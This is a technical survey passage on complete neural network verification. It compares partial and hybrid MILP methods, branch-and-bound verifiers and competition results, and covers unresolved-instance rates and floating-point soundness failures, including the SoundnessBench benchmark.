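On 5×100, the problem for each neuron in the second hidden layer has 48 binary variables. The number falls to 21 to 24 in the third layer, 11 to 14 in the fourth and 6 to 9 in the fifth, because each problem also includes all the earlier layers. The first layer uses none, and the output uses 14 to 17. CNN-B-Adv, which is wider but has fewer layers, uses 200 in the second layer, none in the third and 45 to 300 at the output.

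A test on the third layer of 5×100, for one image, shows the trade-off in limiting the number of binary variables. The width is the average distance between a neuron's lower and upper bounds.

| Binary variables | Average width | Time |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.76 | 2.6 s |
| 10 | 1.37 | 22.5 s |
| 20 | 1.15 | 42.1 s |
| 29 | 1.00 | 373 s |
| 116 (the maximum) | 0.90 | 3,300 s |

Twenty binary variables achieve about 70% of the possible reduction in width in just over 1% of the time.

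Partial MILP leaves most ReLUs relaxed, which makes it incomplete, so all refutations in Hybrid MILP come from α,β-CROWN. Hybrid MILP reverses the usual order of the two stages by running a complete verifier first, with a short time limit, and then a slower incomplete method.

### Choosing the units from one LP solution

The method works only if a few well-chosen ReLUs account for most of the error. Liao and colleagues find them by first solving a linear program in which every unstable ReLU is relaxed. Suppose the aim is an upper bound on a neuron z, and a ReLU feeds z with weight w. In the solution, this ReLU has some input s and some output t. Its true output for that input would be max(0, s), so its score is

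w · (t − max(0, s)).

The score measures how much the ReLU's error contributes to the bound at this solution. Liao and colleagues call the method solution-aware scoring.

The network with output y = p − q from the previous section illustrates the score. Its units are p = ReLU(x) and q = ReLU(x − 1), with x between −2 and 2, and the task is to prove that y is always greater than −0.25. The linear program gives a lower bound of −½, reached at x = 0 with p = 0 and q = ½. The relaxed value of p equals its true output there, so p scores 0. The true output of q would be 0 instead of ½, so q scores ½. Making only q exact raises the lower bound to 0, which proves the property with one binary variable.

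An older layer-by-layer method scored each unit by multiplying the size of the weight by the width of the unit's input range. Both units score 4, so the scores don't show which one matters.

Making a ReLU two layers before z exact changes the inputs of the units it feeds, so the calculation follows that change through the layer in between. If a unit in that layer has a positive weight to z, the linear program places its output on the upper edge of the triangle, and the change is scaled by the slope of that edge. If the weight is negative, the output lies on the true ReLU graph, so the change passes on in full while the unit is active and has no effect while it is inactive. The splitting rules BaBSR and FSB work without the linear program's solution and apply the same slope in both cases.

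Liao and colleagues proved that a ReLU's score is never smaller than the improvement in the bound from making that ReLU alone exact. Making a ReLU with a score of 0 exact therefore doesn't improve the bound by itself, but it may help when other ReLUs are also made exact. In the two-input network with x₇ = ReLU(x₁ + x₂) + ReLU(x₁ − x₂), making either ReLU exact leaves the upper bound at 3, but making both exact lowers it to 2. If the solver returns the solution x₁ = x₂ = 1, the first ReLU has a score of 0, even though it must be made exact to reach the bound of 2.

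On one image for CNN-B-Adv, solution-aware scoring with 10 binary variables matched the precision that a score adapted from FSB reached with 22. In another comparison on the same image, it needed 4 where the older rule needed 24. The scores work poorly as a branching order for Gurobi, however. With 45 binary variables, following them took 448 seconds, compared with 252 for Gurobi's own order, because the scores describe one solution and the search soon moves away from it.

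### Results on the seven networks

The next table gives the unresolved share of the same 100 images for each method, with the average time per image in brackets.

| Network | α,β-CROWN, 2,000 s limit | Refined β-CROWN | Hybrid MILP |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST 5×100 | 50% (1,026 s) | 13% (92 s) | 13% (46 s) |
| MNIST 5×200 | 46% (930 s) | 9% (80 s) | 8% (71 s) |
| MNIST 8×100 | 58% (1,163 s) | 21% (102 s) | 15% (61 s) |
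| MNIST 8×200 | 54% (1,083 s) | 16% (83 s) | 8% (78 s) |
| MNIST 6×500 | 50% (1,002 s) | – | 10% (402 s) |
| CIFAR-10 CNN-B-Adv | 20% (373 s) | – | 11% (417 s) |
| CIFAR-10 residual | 0% (2 s) | – | 0% (2 s) |

Across the six hard networks, the unresolved share falls from 20–58% to 8–15%. On 5×100, α,β-CROWN leaves 57 images unresolved after 10 seconds, and partial MILP verifies 44 of them.

Other complete verifiers also did poorly on 5×100, even with a limit of 10,000 seconds per image. At most 90% of the images could be robust.

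| Verifier | Proved | Average time |
|---|---|---|
| Marabou 2.0 | 28% | 6,200 s |
| Full MILP | 40% | 6,100 s |
| nnenum | 49% | 4,995 s |

Hybrid MILP proved 77%. Its advantage over full MILP comes from dividing the problem and limiting the binary variables, since both use the same solver and the same ReLU encoding.

For one image on the 6×500 network, an attack succeeds at an ε of about 0.11. With 10,000 seconds, α,β-CROWN proved robustness only up to 0.0467, while partial MILP apparently reached 0.1054. (The paper prints 1.054, but the attack succeeds well below that.) The problems become much harder near the threshold, with each call to Gurobi taking an average of 44.6 seconds at ε = 0.1, compared with 1.4 seconds at 0.035.

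### How well the comparison holds up

Much of the improvement on the small networks dates from 2021. Hybrid MILP resolves no more images than refined β-CROWN on 5×100, one more on 5×200, six more on 8×100 and eight more on 8×200, though it is faster on all four. Its main advance is also running on the two larger networks.

The samples are small, and five of the six hard networks are fully connected MNIST classifiers. With 100 images, a 13% share has a margin of error of about seven percentage points. Refined β-CROWN's results were similar on the larger sample, with between 12.7% and 20.0% unresolved on 1,000 images and between 9% and 21% on the first 100.

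The average times also understate how long the second stage takes, because it runs on only some of the images. Subtracting the first stage's time and dividing by the number of images passed on gives roughly 70 to 130 seconds per image for partial MILP on the four smallest networks, about 13 minutes on 6×500 and half an hour on CNN-B-Adv. Liao and colleagues give the usual limit in VNN-COMP as 300 seconds, so the method would have to use far fewer binary variables to help with the larger networks there.

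The choice of verifiers to compare against matters most on CNN-B-Adv. Liao and colleagues did not run GCP-CROWN because they had no access to CPLEX. They infer that Hybrid MILP is more accurate than GCP-CROWN from the results of Zhang and colleagues, in which GCP-CROWN proved only two percentage points more than β-CROWN. (They also quote 27% from that paper as the result for refined β-CROWN, but that figure is for the MILP solver alone.) They tested α,β-CROWN with the settings published for the 2021 experiments, changing only the time limits, and did not test BICCOS.

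BICCOS appears to do about as well on this network. The next table compares published results. Its last column gives the proofs as a share of the images that could be robust, because the first 100 images are somewhat harder than the first 200.

| Method on CNN-B-Adv | Images | Proved | At most robust | Share of possibly robust images proved |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| β-CROWN, 2021 | 200 | 46.5% | 65% | 72% |
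| GCP-CROWN, 2022 | 200 | 48.5% | 65% | 75% |
| BICCOS, original result | 200 | 54.5% | 65% | 84% |
| BICCOS, later rerun | 200 | 51.0% | 65% | 78% |
| Clip-and-Verify with BICCOS | 200 | 51.5% | 65% | 79% |
| Hybrid MILP | 100 | 51% | 62% | 82% |

The original BICCOS result used a limit of 200 seconds, less than half of Hybrid MILP's average time. The rerun in *Clip-and-Verify* (2025) scored 3.5 points lower, so the uncertainty in BICCOS's score is larger than its difference from Hybrid MILP's. Liao and colleagues conclude that there is no alternative to partial MILP on hard instances and that other methods are more than ten times slower. The BICCOS results on CNN-B-Adv contradict this. The evidence for using some MILP is much stronger on the fully connected networks, where both refined β-CROWN and Hybrid MILP leave far fewer images unresolved than branch and bound alone.

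### Fewer binary variables in 2026

Xu, Zhang and Du (2026), in *SART*, also solve a series of small MILPs layer by layer, but they reduce the number of binary variables without giving up exactness. They start from the identity

ReLU(z) = (z + |z|)/2.

When a solver minimises a sum in which |z| has a positive coefficient, it pushes |z| down to its true value, so the unit needs no binary variable. Only a negative coefficient requires one. In the example with y = p − q, minimising y requires a binary variable for q but not for p, which agrees with p's score of 0 above.

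This reduction applies only to the last layer of ReLUs before the neuron in question. Xu, Zhang and Du proved that no such reduction is possible in earlier layers unless P = NP. Their verifier, LayerABS, therefore treats each layer in turn as if it were the last, and uses the resulting bounds to show that units in later layers are stable.

The saving is greatest when positive and negative weights are balanced. Suppose 20 unstable units feed a neuron. With ten weights of each sign, its lower and upper bounds each need ten binary variables, for a total of at most 2 × 2¹⁰ = 2,048 combinations. With 18 weights of one sign and two of the other, the total is 2¹⁸ + 2², or about 262,000. The standard encoding allows 2 × 2²⁰, about two million.

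LayerABS lowered timeout rates by up to 40% relative to β-CROWN and up to 22% relative to MIPVerify, the MILP verifier of Tjeng and colleagues. Its running time was up to 66.7% shorter than β-CROWN's and up to 58.3% shorter than MIPVerify's. Without over-approximation, the new encoding cut the time of a standard MILP by up to 34.4%.

Branch and bound has also improved without MILP. Davis, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Lookahead Branching for Neural Network Verification*, describe a method that tries possible splits before choosing one and keeps the facts learned from these trials. They show that FSB is a special case of this method. Adding lookahead to Marabou and α,β-CROWN made verification consistently faster and allowed the solvers to resolve up to 57% more instances.

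## How many cases remain unresolved

The share of cases that the two-stage procedure leaves unresolved varies too widely for any one figure to be typical. Under the same time limit, α,β-CROWN left more than half of the images unresolved on some small MNIST networks and none on a much larger CIFAR-10 network. The variation comes partly from the networks and properties, and partly from how researchers choose and count their instances.

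### Three quantities and their denominators

Published results report three different quantities:

- The share left by the first stage consists of the instances that the attack did not refute and the fast verifier did not prove.
- The share left at the end consists of the instances on which the complete solver also ran out of time.
- The gap is the difference between the share of images that no attack breaks and the share that a verifier proves robust.

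The gap between the share of cases proved robust and the share that survive the attack equals the unresolved share only if the complete solver finds no counterexamples that the attack missed. In the experiment by Tjeng and colleagues at ε = 0.4, the gap was almost ten percentage points, but the unresolved share was zero because the solver found a counterexample for every image in the gap. When a paper reports only proofs and attacks, the gap is therefore an upper limit on the unresolved share.

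The unresolved share depends just as much on which images are counted. Wang and colleagues tested β-CROWN on 200 images with CNN-B-Adv, the adversarially trained CIFAR-10 classifier from the previous section. For 70 of the images, either the network misclassified the image or an attack succeeded, so at most 130 could be robust. Plain bound propagation proved 43 of these robust. β-CROWN proved 93 robust and left 37 unresolved.

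| Percentage of | After the first stage | At the end |
|---|---|---|
| all 200 images | 43.5% | 18.5% |
| the 130 images that could be robust | 66.9% | 28.5% |
| the 87 images that the first stage left open | 100% | 42.5% |
| all 200 images, with refuted ones counted as "not proved" | 78.5% | 53.5% |

All four rows describe the same experiment. The last row is the easiest to misread because its 53.5% covers 107 images, 70 of which already have a definite answer.

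### Both shares on the same images

Wang and colleagues tested other networks in the same way, so both shares can be calculated for each. The percentages below are out of all images, 1,000 per network in the first seven rows and 200 in the others.

| Network | Training | ε | After the first stage | At the end |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, 5×100 | normal | 0.026 | 68.2% | 14.3% |
| MNIST, 8×100 | normal | 0.026 | 63.8% | 20.0% |
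| MNIST, convolutional, 3,604 units | normal | 0.12 | 57.4% | 0.5% |
| MNIST, convolutional, 34,688 units | for robustness | 0.3 | 9.3% | 1.1% |
| CIFAR-10, convolutional, 4,852 units | for robustness | 2/255 | 12.2% | 1.8% |
| CIFAR-10, convolutional, 62,464 units | for robustness | 2/255 | 12.9% | 3.4% |
| CIFAR-10, residual, 107,496 units | on Wong and Kolter's bounds | 8/255 | 0.7% | 0% |
| MNIST, CNN-A-Adv | on attacks | 0.3 | 75.5% | 6.0% |
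| CIFAR-10, CNN-A-Adv | on attacks | 2/255 | 14.5% | 6.0% |
| CIFAR-10, CNN-B-Adv | on attacks | 2/255 | 43.5% | 18.5% |

(On the first two networks, β-CROWN had help from a MILP solver.)

The share of images left open after the first stage poorly predicts the share still open at the end. The first stage left 75.5% of the images open on the MNIST version of CNN-A-Adv and only 43.5% on CNN-B-Adv, but CNN-B-Adv had three times as many open images at the end. The second stage's results depend on how many splits each open image needs, which the number of open images does not measure.

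### The strength of the first stage

The share of cases the first stage leaves unresolved also depends on which fast verifier it uses. On the MNIST version of CNN-A-Adv, CROWN or DeepPoly verified 1% of the images, PRIMA 44.5% and SDP-FO 43.4%. SDP-FO uses semidefinite programming, a relaxation that can be tighter than linear bounds but takes far more computation. A first stage using PRIMA would leave 32% of the images unresolved, compared with 75.5% for CROWN or DeepPoly.

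A stronger first stage does not necessarily make the whole procedure faster. PRIMA took an average of 136 seconds per image on this network, and SDP-FO takes two to three hours on a GPU to rule out a single wrong label. β-CROWN started from much weaker bounds but verified 70.5% of the images and took 21 seconds per image.

### Perturbation size

The percentage of all test images left unresolved can rise steeply with ε, as Salman and colleagues found for small MNIST networks.

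| Training | ε | Left by the fast method | Left by the complete verifier |
|---|---|---|---|
| Normal | 0.02 | 24.9% | 3.3% |
| Normal | 0.03 | 55.4% | 28.3% |
| On attacks | 0.05 | 27.0% | 5.3% |
| On attacks | 0.1 | 55.1% | 18.2% |

For the normally trained network, increasing ε from 0.02 to 0.03 multiplied the final share of unresolved cases by more than eight. A larger ε makes more ReLUs unstable and brings more images close to the threshold at which a counterexample first appears, where verification is difficult.

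As in Neurify's results, the share of unresolved cases falls again once ε is so large that counterexamples are easy to find.

Researchers often pick ε from the difficult part of this range, as Singh and colleagues did for RefineZono and kPoly. Wang and colleagues reused the kPoly values for the first seven networks in their table. When a large share of cases remains unresolved in such an experiment, the choice of ε is part of the reason. The same network might have almost no unresolved cases at half that ε.

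### Depth and width

Bounds on hidden neurons tend to loosen from layer to layer, so deeper networks are usually harder to verify. In the results for β-CROWN with MILP, going from five hidden layers to eight at the same ε raised the final share of unresolved cases by five to six percentage points, both for layers of 100 neurons and for layers of 200.

Davis and colleagues found a similar pattern with Marabou on MNIST networks. They tested 500 instances per network with a 30-minute limit. The figures here are for the BaBSR splitting rule with lookahead.

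| Hidden layers | Neurons in total | Unresolved |
|---|---|---|
| 2 of 256 | 512 | 26% |
| 4 of 256 | 1,024 | 43% |
| 6 of 256 | 1,536 | 49% |
| 20 of 20 | 400 | 62% |

The last network has the fewest neurons but the largest unresolved share, so the total number of neurons clearly does not explain the difference. Depth may not explain all of it, because the networks may differ in robustness as well as in shape.

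*Neural Network Verification with Branch-and-Bound for General Nonlinearities* (Shi, Jin and colleagues, 2024) introduced GenBaB, the part of α,β-CROWN that splits activation functions other than ReLU. GenBaB left more instances unresolved on networks with wider layers. On CIFAR-10 networks that use the sine function, it left 40% unresolved with layers of 100 neurons, 65% with 200 and 78% with 500. For GELU, a smooth relative of ReLU, the figures were 18%, 35% and 61%.

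Depth had a less consistent effect in the same experiments. Increasing the number of 100-neuron layers from four to six raised the share of unresolved cases from 51% to 90% for tanh networks, but lowered it from 42% to 36% for sigmoid networks. These comparisons are rough because Shi and colleagues selected a separate set of difficult images for each network.

### Training for verifiability

How a network was trained can affect the number of unresolved cases more than its size does. The first stage left 68.2% of the images unresolved on the 5×100 network but only 0.7% on the much larger residual network, which had been trained with Wong and Kolter's method and was therefore easier to verify but less accurate.

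Adversarial training also reduces the number of unresolved cases, though less reliably. Wang and colleagues tested two versions of each of three CIFAR-10 networks. The second version, marked with the suffix "-4", appears to have been trained on larger perturbations. All results are for ε = 2/255.

| Network | After the first stage | At the end |
|---|---|---|
| CNN-A-Adv | 14.5% | 6.0% |
| CNN-A-Adv-4 | 8.0% | 3.5% |
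| CNN-A-Mix | 29.5% | 11.5% |
| CNN-A-Mix-4 | 19.5% | 7.0% |
| CNN-B-Adv | 43.5% | 18.5% |
| CNN-B-Adv-4 | 20.0% | 9.5% |

In each pair, the "-4" version left roughly half as many images unresolved at the end. The share of images that could be robust fell only slightly for two of the networks and rose from 53% to 57.5% for CNN-A-Mix.

Verification can leave few cases unresolved even when a network was trained normally. β-CROWN left 0.5% of the images unresolved on the convolutional MNIST network with 3,604 units.

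### Activation functions

Splitting works best for ReLUs, because a ReLU is exactly linear on each side of zero. For an input between −1 and 1, the triangle enclosing the ReLU has an area of 0.5, and one split at zero reduces this to 0. No finite number of splits reduces the area to 0 for the function x², which also occurs in some networks. Enclosing x² between a chord and a tangent over the same range leaves an area of 2. Splitting at zero reduces this to 0.5, and splitting both halves again reduces it to 0.125.

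The best place to split also varies. Before verification, GenBaB tries many ranges for each function and looks for the split point that leaves the smallest total area between the upper and lower lines on the two sides. It saves these points in a table and looks them up during the search. Building the table takes between 49 seconds and about 13 minutes per network. To choose which neuron to split, GenBaB uses linear bounds saved from the first stage to estimate the new bound for each candidate.

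Shi and colleagues tested it on the first 100 MNIST test images, with a 300-second limit. The first stage here is α,β-CROWN without branching.

| Network | ε | After the first stage | At the end |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sigmoid, 6×100 | 0.015 | 31% | 22% |
| Sigmoid, 6×200 | 0.012 | 18% | 16% |
| Sigmoid, 9×100 | 0.015 | 30% | 30% |
| Sigmoid, convolutional | 0.014 | 13% | 5% |
| Tanh, 6×100 | 0.006 | 29% | 29% |
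| Tanh, 6×200 | 0.002 | 25% | 19% |
| Tanh, 9×100 | 0.006 | 38% | 37% |
| Tanh, convolutional | 0.005 | 29% | 23% |

Branching resolved at most nine further images on any of these networks, and none on two of them. Shi and colleagues suspect that the initial bounds on the remaining images were too loose for branching to tighten sufficiently, possibly because these networks were not trained for robustness.

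The second stage achieved much more on GenBaB's own CIFAR-10 networks, which were trained on adversarial examples. On a sine network with four layers of 100 neurons, α,β-CROWN without branching verified 4 of 100 difficult images, and GenBaB verified 60. Most of the gain came from a better rule for choosing which neurons to branch on. A version that used an adapted BaBSR rule and split every range in the middle verified only 9 images, and replacing that rule raised the number to 56.

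Architectures with several kinds of nonlinear operations gave mixed results. Vision transformers split an image into patches and combine information from them using multiplication, division and exponentials. LSTMs process their input in sequence and multiply sigmoid values by tanh values.

| CIFAR-10 network | Images that could be robust | Proved without branching | Proved with GenBaB |
|---|---|---|---|
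| Transformer, 1 layer, 3 heads | 67 | 1 | 49 |
| Transformer, 1 layer, 6 heads | 92 | 3 | 72 |
| Transformer, 2 layers, 3 heads | 72 | 11 | 65 |
| Transformer, 2 layers, 6 heads | 69 | 7 | 56 |
| LSTM, 32 hidden neurons | 100 | 16 | 20 |
| LSTM, 64 hidden neurons | 100 | 9 | 14 |

The large gains on transformers came almost entirely from splitting on their ReLUs. When Shi and colleagues allowed splits on ReLUs only, they still verified 47, 70, 63 and 55 images on the four transformers. The LSTMs have no ReLUs, and at least 80% of their images remained unresolved.

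### Time limits

Raising the time limit resolves few additional instances. On the Base, Wide and Deep networks, β-CROWN with FSB resolved over 90% of the instances within 10 seconds, which left fewer than 10% for the rest of the hour.

In VNN-COMP, the time limit for each instance often reflects the number of instances in the benchmark more than their difficulty, because the limits can total at most six hours per benchmark. ACAS Xu has 186 instances with 116 seconds each, while SafeNLP has 1,080 with 20 seconds each. Ladner and colleagues describe the same cap for 2026. A competition timeout does not show that an instance cannot be solved, since an applied project with one important property could allow days.

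Better algorithms have reduced the share of unresolved cases more than longer runs have. Reluplex left 5 of 171 ACAS Xu instances unresolved in 2017, though some runs took days. In 2025, α,β-CROWN, NeuralSAT and nnenum each resolved all 186 instances within a 116-second limit.

### Competition results

Kaulen and colleagues report results for 25 benchmarks in VNN-COMP 2025, 16 in the regular track and 9 in the extended one. α,β-CROWN resolved every instance on 16 of them. One of these 16 is SAT ReLU, which encodes random logic formulas as networks, as the NP-completeness proof does. Three tools resolved all 100 of its instances, which have up to 100 logical variables each. These particular formulas were therefore practical to solve despite the problem's worst-case hardness.

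The table covers the other nine benchmarks and uses the results that allow a small tolerance for rounding. An instance cannot be both proved and refuted, so adding the most proofs by any one tool to the most refutations by any one tool, then dividing by the number of instances, gives a minimum for the share that at least one tool resolved.

| Benchmark | Instances | Resolved by the best tool | Resolved by any tool |
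|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-100 | 200 | 64.5% | at least 64.5% |
| CORA | 180 | 85.0% | at least 85.0% |
| TinyImageNet | 200 | 87.5% | at least 87.5% |
| MetaRoom | 100 | 99.0% | 100% |
| Vision transformers | 200 | 62.5% | at least 62.5% |
| ReluSplitter | 220 | 77.7% | at least 77.7% |
| YOLO (object detection) | 72 | 84.7% | at least 84.7% |
| ML4ACOPF (power grids) | 69 | 91.3% | at least 91.3% |
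| Traffic signs | 45 | 95.6% | at least 95.6% |

The table leaves out NNV's results on CIFAR-100 and YOLO. NNV reported 190 proofs on CIFAR-100 and 71 on YOLO, more than any other tool, but it has a mode that gives only probabilistic guarantees. The organisers penalised 19 of the CIFAR-100 proofs as incorrect.

In the regular track, α,β-CROWN left 124 of 2,699 instances (4.6%) unresolved. CIFAR-100, CORA and TinyImageNet account for 123 of them. SafeNLP, whose networks have only 128 hidden ReLUs, supplies 40% of all instances, and without it the unresolved share would be 7.7%. In the extended track, the unresolved share was 19.1%.

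α,β-CROWN also won in 2026, when Ladner and colleagues list 13 tools. Vibecheck, a newcomer from Stony Brook University, came second, ahead of PyRAT and NeuralSAT.

### Benchmarks without the easy cases

Some of the largest unresolved shares come from benchmarks that exclude easy instances. For CIFAR-100 and TinyImageNet, the α,β-CROWN team drew random test images and removed those that plain CROWN could prove. For the vision transformers, they also removed images on which an attack succeeded. This filtering makes sense for comparing strong verifiers, because instances that every tool solves in a second don't help rank them.

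For estimating the workload of a second stage, however, the filter is misleading. By construction, plain CROWN leaves 100% of the remaining instances open. If it would have proved a share d of the original images, then

open share of the original images = (1 − d) × open share of the benchmark.

α,β-CROWN left 35.5% of the CIFAR-100 benchmark unresolved. If plain CROWN had proved half of the original images, this would correspond to about 18% of them. The true value of d may well be high, because the training of these networks already used CROWN's bounds.

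Filtering the test images can strongly affect how many cases the first stage resolves. In the two sets of GenBaB experiments, plain CROWN verified between 18% and 65% of the unfiltered MNIST images, depending on the network, but none of the filtered CIFAR-10 images.

ReluSplitter also produces benchmarks that are difficult by design. It rewrites an existing network to compute the same function with fewer stable neurons. Verifiers left 22.3% of its cases unresolved, which shows how much they rely on stable neurons, but ordinary networks are not rewritten this way.

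### Which instances needed branching

In their experiments with α,β-CROWN, Davis and colleagues report how many instances the verifier settled in total and how many of these needed branch and bound. The difference is the number that the initial attack or the first-stage bounds had already settled. The table gives the results with lookahead.

| Network | Instances | Settled before branching | Settled by branching | Not settled | Time limit |
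|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-100 | 200 | 22 | 90 | 88 | 360 s |
| CIFAR-10, residual | 72 | 40 | 20 | 12 | 360 s |
| CIFAR-10, CNN-A-Mix | 200 | 51 | 32 | 117 | 200 s |
| CIFAR-10, CNN-B-Adv | 200 | 46 | 47 | 107 | 450 s |
| MNIST, CNN-A-Adv | 200 | 34 | 107 | 59 | 200 s |
| TinyImageNet | 200 | 13 | 117 | 70 | 360 s |

Of the 619 settled instances, 206 (a third) did not need branching. The proportion ranged from 10% on TinyImageNet to 67% on the CIFAR-10 residual network.

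The "not settled" column probably overstates how many cases remained unresolved, because the paper's totals seem to count only proofs. The paper describes them as including refutations, but on CNN-A-Mix, CNN-B-Adv and the MNIST network they equal the numbers of images that β-CROWN had proved robust in 2021. If we exclude the images that were misclassified or that attacks could break according to the 2021 results, about 23 images remain unresolved on CNN-A-Mix (11.5%), 37 on CNN-B-Adv (18.5%) and 12 on the MNIST network (6%).

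The identical totals do not mean that verifiers made no progress on these networks in five years, since BICCOS proved more images on CNN-B-Adv.

The comparison with 2021 also shows how much a better first stage helps. On the MNIST network, plain CROWN or DeepPoly proved only 2 of the 200 images, while α,β-CROWN settled 34 before branching, presumably because it optimises the slopes of its linear bounds. The increase was small on CNN-A-Mix (from 47 to 51) and CNN-B-Adv (from 43 to 46).

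### Aviation networks

Three of the 2025 benchmarks come from aviation, and the best tools left none of their instances unresolved:

- ACAS Xu, the collision-avoidance system, has 139 proved and 47 refuted instances.
- Collins Aerospace supplied networks that estimate the remaining useful life of aircraft parts from sensor readings. The properties require, for example, that the estimate stays nearly the same when a few readings change. Six tools resolved all 62 instances, with 39 proofs and 23 refutations.
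- LinearizeNN contains a controller that keeps a taxiing aircraft on the centre line. The task is to show that its output stays close to a simple linear model. The best tools proved 59 of the 60 instances and refuted one.

Small input spaces help explain these results. ACAS Xu has five inputs and the taxiing benchmark has four, so a verifier can divide the input region into boxes small enough for even loose bounds to settle each one. The Collins networks have 400 to 800 inputs, but only 2 to 16 of them vary at a time in the robustness properties. The taxiing benchmark avoids the large number of inputs in a camera image by placing an image generator in front of the controller. The generator's four inputs describe the aircraft's position, its heading and two features of the scene. A proof therefore covers only images that the generator can produce.

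These figures are weak evidence about aviation systems that process camera images directly, where each pixel is a separate input. Resolved cases can also need further work. A quarter of the ACAS Xu instances and more than a third of the Collins instances ended with a counterexample, so engineers have to decide whether the violation matters.

### Results by study

The table lists one result from each study. Percentages are of all instances tested, except in the DeepPoly and RefineZono rows, where they are of correctly classified images and include images that have counterexamples.

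| Study | Year | Network | ε | After the first stage | At the end | Time limit |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Katz and colleagues | 2017 | ACAS Xu, 300 ReLUs | ten properties | no first stage | 2.9% | none given |
| Tjeng and colleagues | 2017 | MNIST, convolutional, 4,804 ReLUs | 0.4 | 23.27% | 0% | 1,200 s |
| Neurify | 2018 | MNIST, convolutional, 4,804 ReLUs | 5/255 | 58% | 12% | 1 h |
| DeepPoly | 2019 | MNIST, convolutional, 34,688 units | 0.3 | 57% | no second stage | 88 s on average |
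| RefineZono | 2019 | MNIST, 3×50 | 0.03 | over 60% | 15% | 28 s on average |
| Wang and colleagues | 2021 | CIFAR-10, CNN-B-Adv | 2/255 | 43.5% | 18.5% | 32 s on average |
| Shi and colleagues | 2024 | MNIST, sigmoid, 6×100 | 0.015 | 31% | 22% | 300 s |
| Hybrid MILP | 2025 | MNIST, 5×100 | 0.026 | 57% | 13% | 46 s on average |
| Kaulen and colleagues | 2025 | CIFAR-100, two residual networks | varies | 100% of plain CROWN's failures | 35.5% | 100 s |
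| Davis and colleagues | 2026 | MNIST, CNN-A-Adv | 0.3 | about 60% | about 6% | 200 s |

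## Wrong answers from tools that are sound in theory

A count of resolved instances is accurate only if every "proved" result is correct. A soundness theorem guarantees this only if the verifier calculates with exact real numbers and its code implements the algorithm faithfully. In practice, verifiers round their numbers and contain bugs, and either can produce a false proof.

### How rounding produces a false proof

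Networks and most verifiers use floating-point numbers, which keep a fixed number of significant digits. Suppose a computer keeps three digits and rounds to the nearest number it can store. Between 100 and 1,000, it can store only whole numbers. A network's output is y = a + b + c, where a is at most 100 and b and c are at most 0.4 each. The property that y never exceeds 100 is false, because y can reach 100.8.

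| Arithmetic | Bound on a + b | Bound on y | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exact | 100.4 | 100.8 | not proved |
| Rounded to nearest | 100 | 100 | "proved", wrongly |
| Rounded up | 101 | 102 | not proved |

The order of the additions matters too. Adding b and c first gives 0.8, and 100 + 0.8 rounds to 101, which avoids the false proof. Different processors may add the same numbers in different orders, so one network can give slightly different outputs for the same input.

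This also makes it unclear which network the proof is about. If the network itself runs on the three-digit computer and adds from left to right, its output never exceeds 100, so the property is true of the running program but false of the mathematical formula.

Real rounding errors are much smaller, because a 32-bit number keeps about seven significant digits and a 64-bit number about sixteen. They matter when the margin is close to zero, which happens often in complete verifiers because they stop splitting a subproblem as soon as its bound becomes positive. Troxell and colleagues cite Jia and Rinard, who exploited floating-point errors in verified networks, and Zombori and colleagues, who fooled a complete verifier.

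### Guarantees in the two stages

Singh and colleagues' DeepPoly avoids false proofs of this kind by rounding every lower bound down and every upper bound up (outward rounding). It also replaces each coefficient with a small interval that contains the exact value. During back-substitution, the sign of a coefficient determines whether DeepPoly inserts a variable's upper or lower expression. If the coefficient's interval contains both positive and negative values, DeepPoly inserts the variable's numerical bounds instead. For sigmoid and tanh units, rounding can make a bounding line cross the curve it should bound, which happens often when the perturbation is small. DeepPoly detects this and uses a plain interval instead.

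Singh and colleagues state that Reluplex and Fast-Lin are unsound under floating-point arithmetic. To limit rounding error, Reluplex inserts its current values into the original equations after every 5,000 pivots and adds up the discrepancies. If the total exceeds 10⁻⁶, it rebuilds its current equations from the original ones. This keeps the error small but doesn't guarantee a correct answer, and Reluplex's developers left full soundness for later work.

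ETH Zurich's ERAN toolbox is sound under floating-point arithmetic except for the linear and mixed-integer solver called by RefineZono and its DeepPoly-based counterpart, RefinePoly. ERAN's complete mode also relies on mixed-integer programming. A proof from DeepPoly alone is therefore guaranteed against rounding errors, but a proof that relies on the solver is not. The solver also receives the harder instances, which tend to have smaller margins and so are more sensitive to rounding.

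MILP solvers accept solutions that break their constraints by a small amount, such as one where a binary variable equals 0.00001 instead of 0. For a ReLU with an upper bound of u = 1,000, the constraint y ≤ u·a then allows an output of 0.01 where the true output is 0. This tolerance adds solutions that the network cannot produce, which can lead to false violations. Rounding inside the solver can also remove real solutions, which can lead to false proofs.

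The second stage also depends on the first. If the first stage wrongly reports that a ReLU is always active, the solver never examines the inactive case, and its proof may be wrong even if its own arithmetic is exact.

Of the seven tool descriptions that Kaulen and colleagues reproduce from the 2025 competition, only PyRAT's claims soundness under floating-point arithmetic.

### SoundnessBench: false properties with hidden counterexamples

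Most benchmarks cannot reveal a false proof, because nobody knows the correct answer on the hardest instances. SoundnessBench addresses this by planting counterexamples. Zhou and colleagues start from random inputs with random labels. For half of the inputs, they choose a point x′ near a corner of the region and train the network to misclassify it. The other half have no planted counterexample, so that developers cannot assume every property is false.

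The training has two conflicting aims. The first is to make the wrong label k win at x′, which the loss term

max(0, fₜ(x′) − fₖ(x′) + 0.01)

encourages, where t is the correct label. The term stops pushing once the wrong label leads by 0.01, because a larger lead would make the counterexample easier to find. The second aim is to make the network resist attacks everywhere else. For this, training uses the attack inputs from the last 300 rounds as well as the newest ones. When Zhou and colleagues used only the newest, no planted counterexample stayed hidden.

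The researchers ran PGD with 1,000 restarts and 5,000 steps, and AutoAttack, a combination of several attacks, and kept only the counterexamples that both missed. These lie in tiny regions of the input space. On two networks the researchers examined, changing each input value by less than 0.001 on average was enough to restore the correct label, while the allowed perturbation ε was 0.2 or 0.5.

They then tested four verifiers with a limit of 100 seconds per instance. Every "proved" in this table is wrong.

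| Verifier | False properties tested | "Proved" | Counterexample found |
|---|---|---|---|
| α,β-CROWN, splitting activations | 206 | 10 | 10 |
| α,β-CROWN, splitting inputs | 206 | 7 | 7 |
| NeuralSAT, splitting activations | 206 | 10 | 6 |
| NeuralSAT, splitting inputs | 206 | 4 | 10 |
| Marabou, 2023 version | 206 | 29 | 3 to 12 |
| Marabou, 2024 version | 186 | 0 | 3 to 21 |
| PyRAT | 186 | 0 | 0 |

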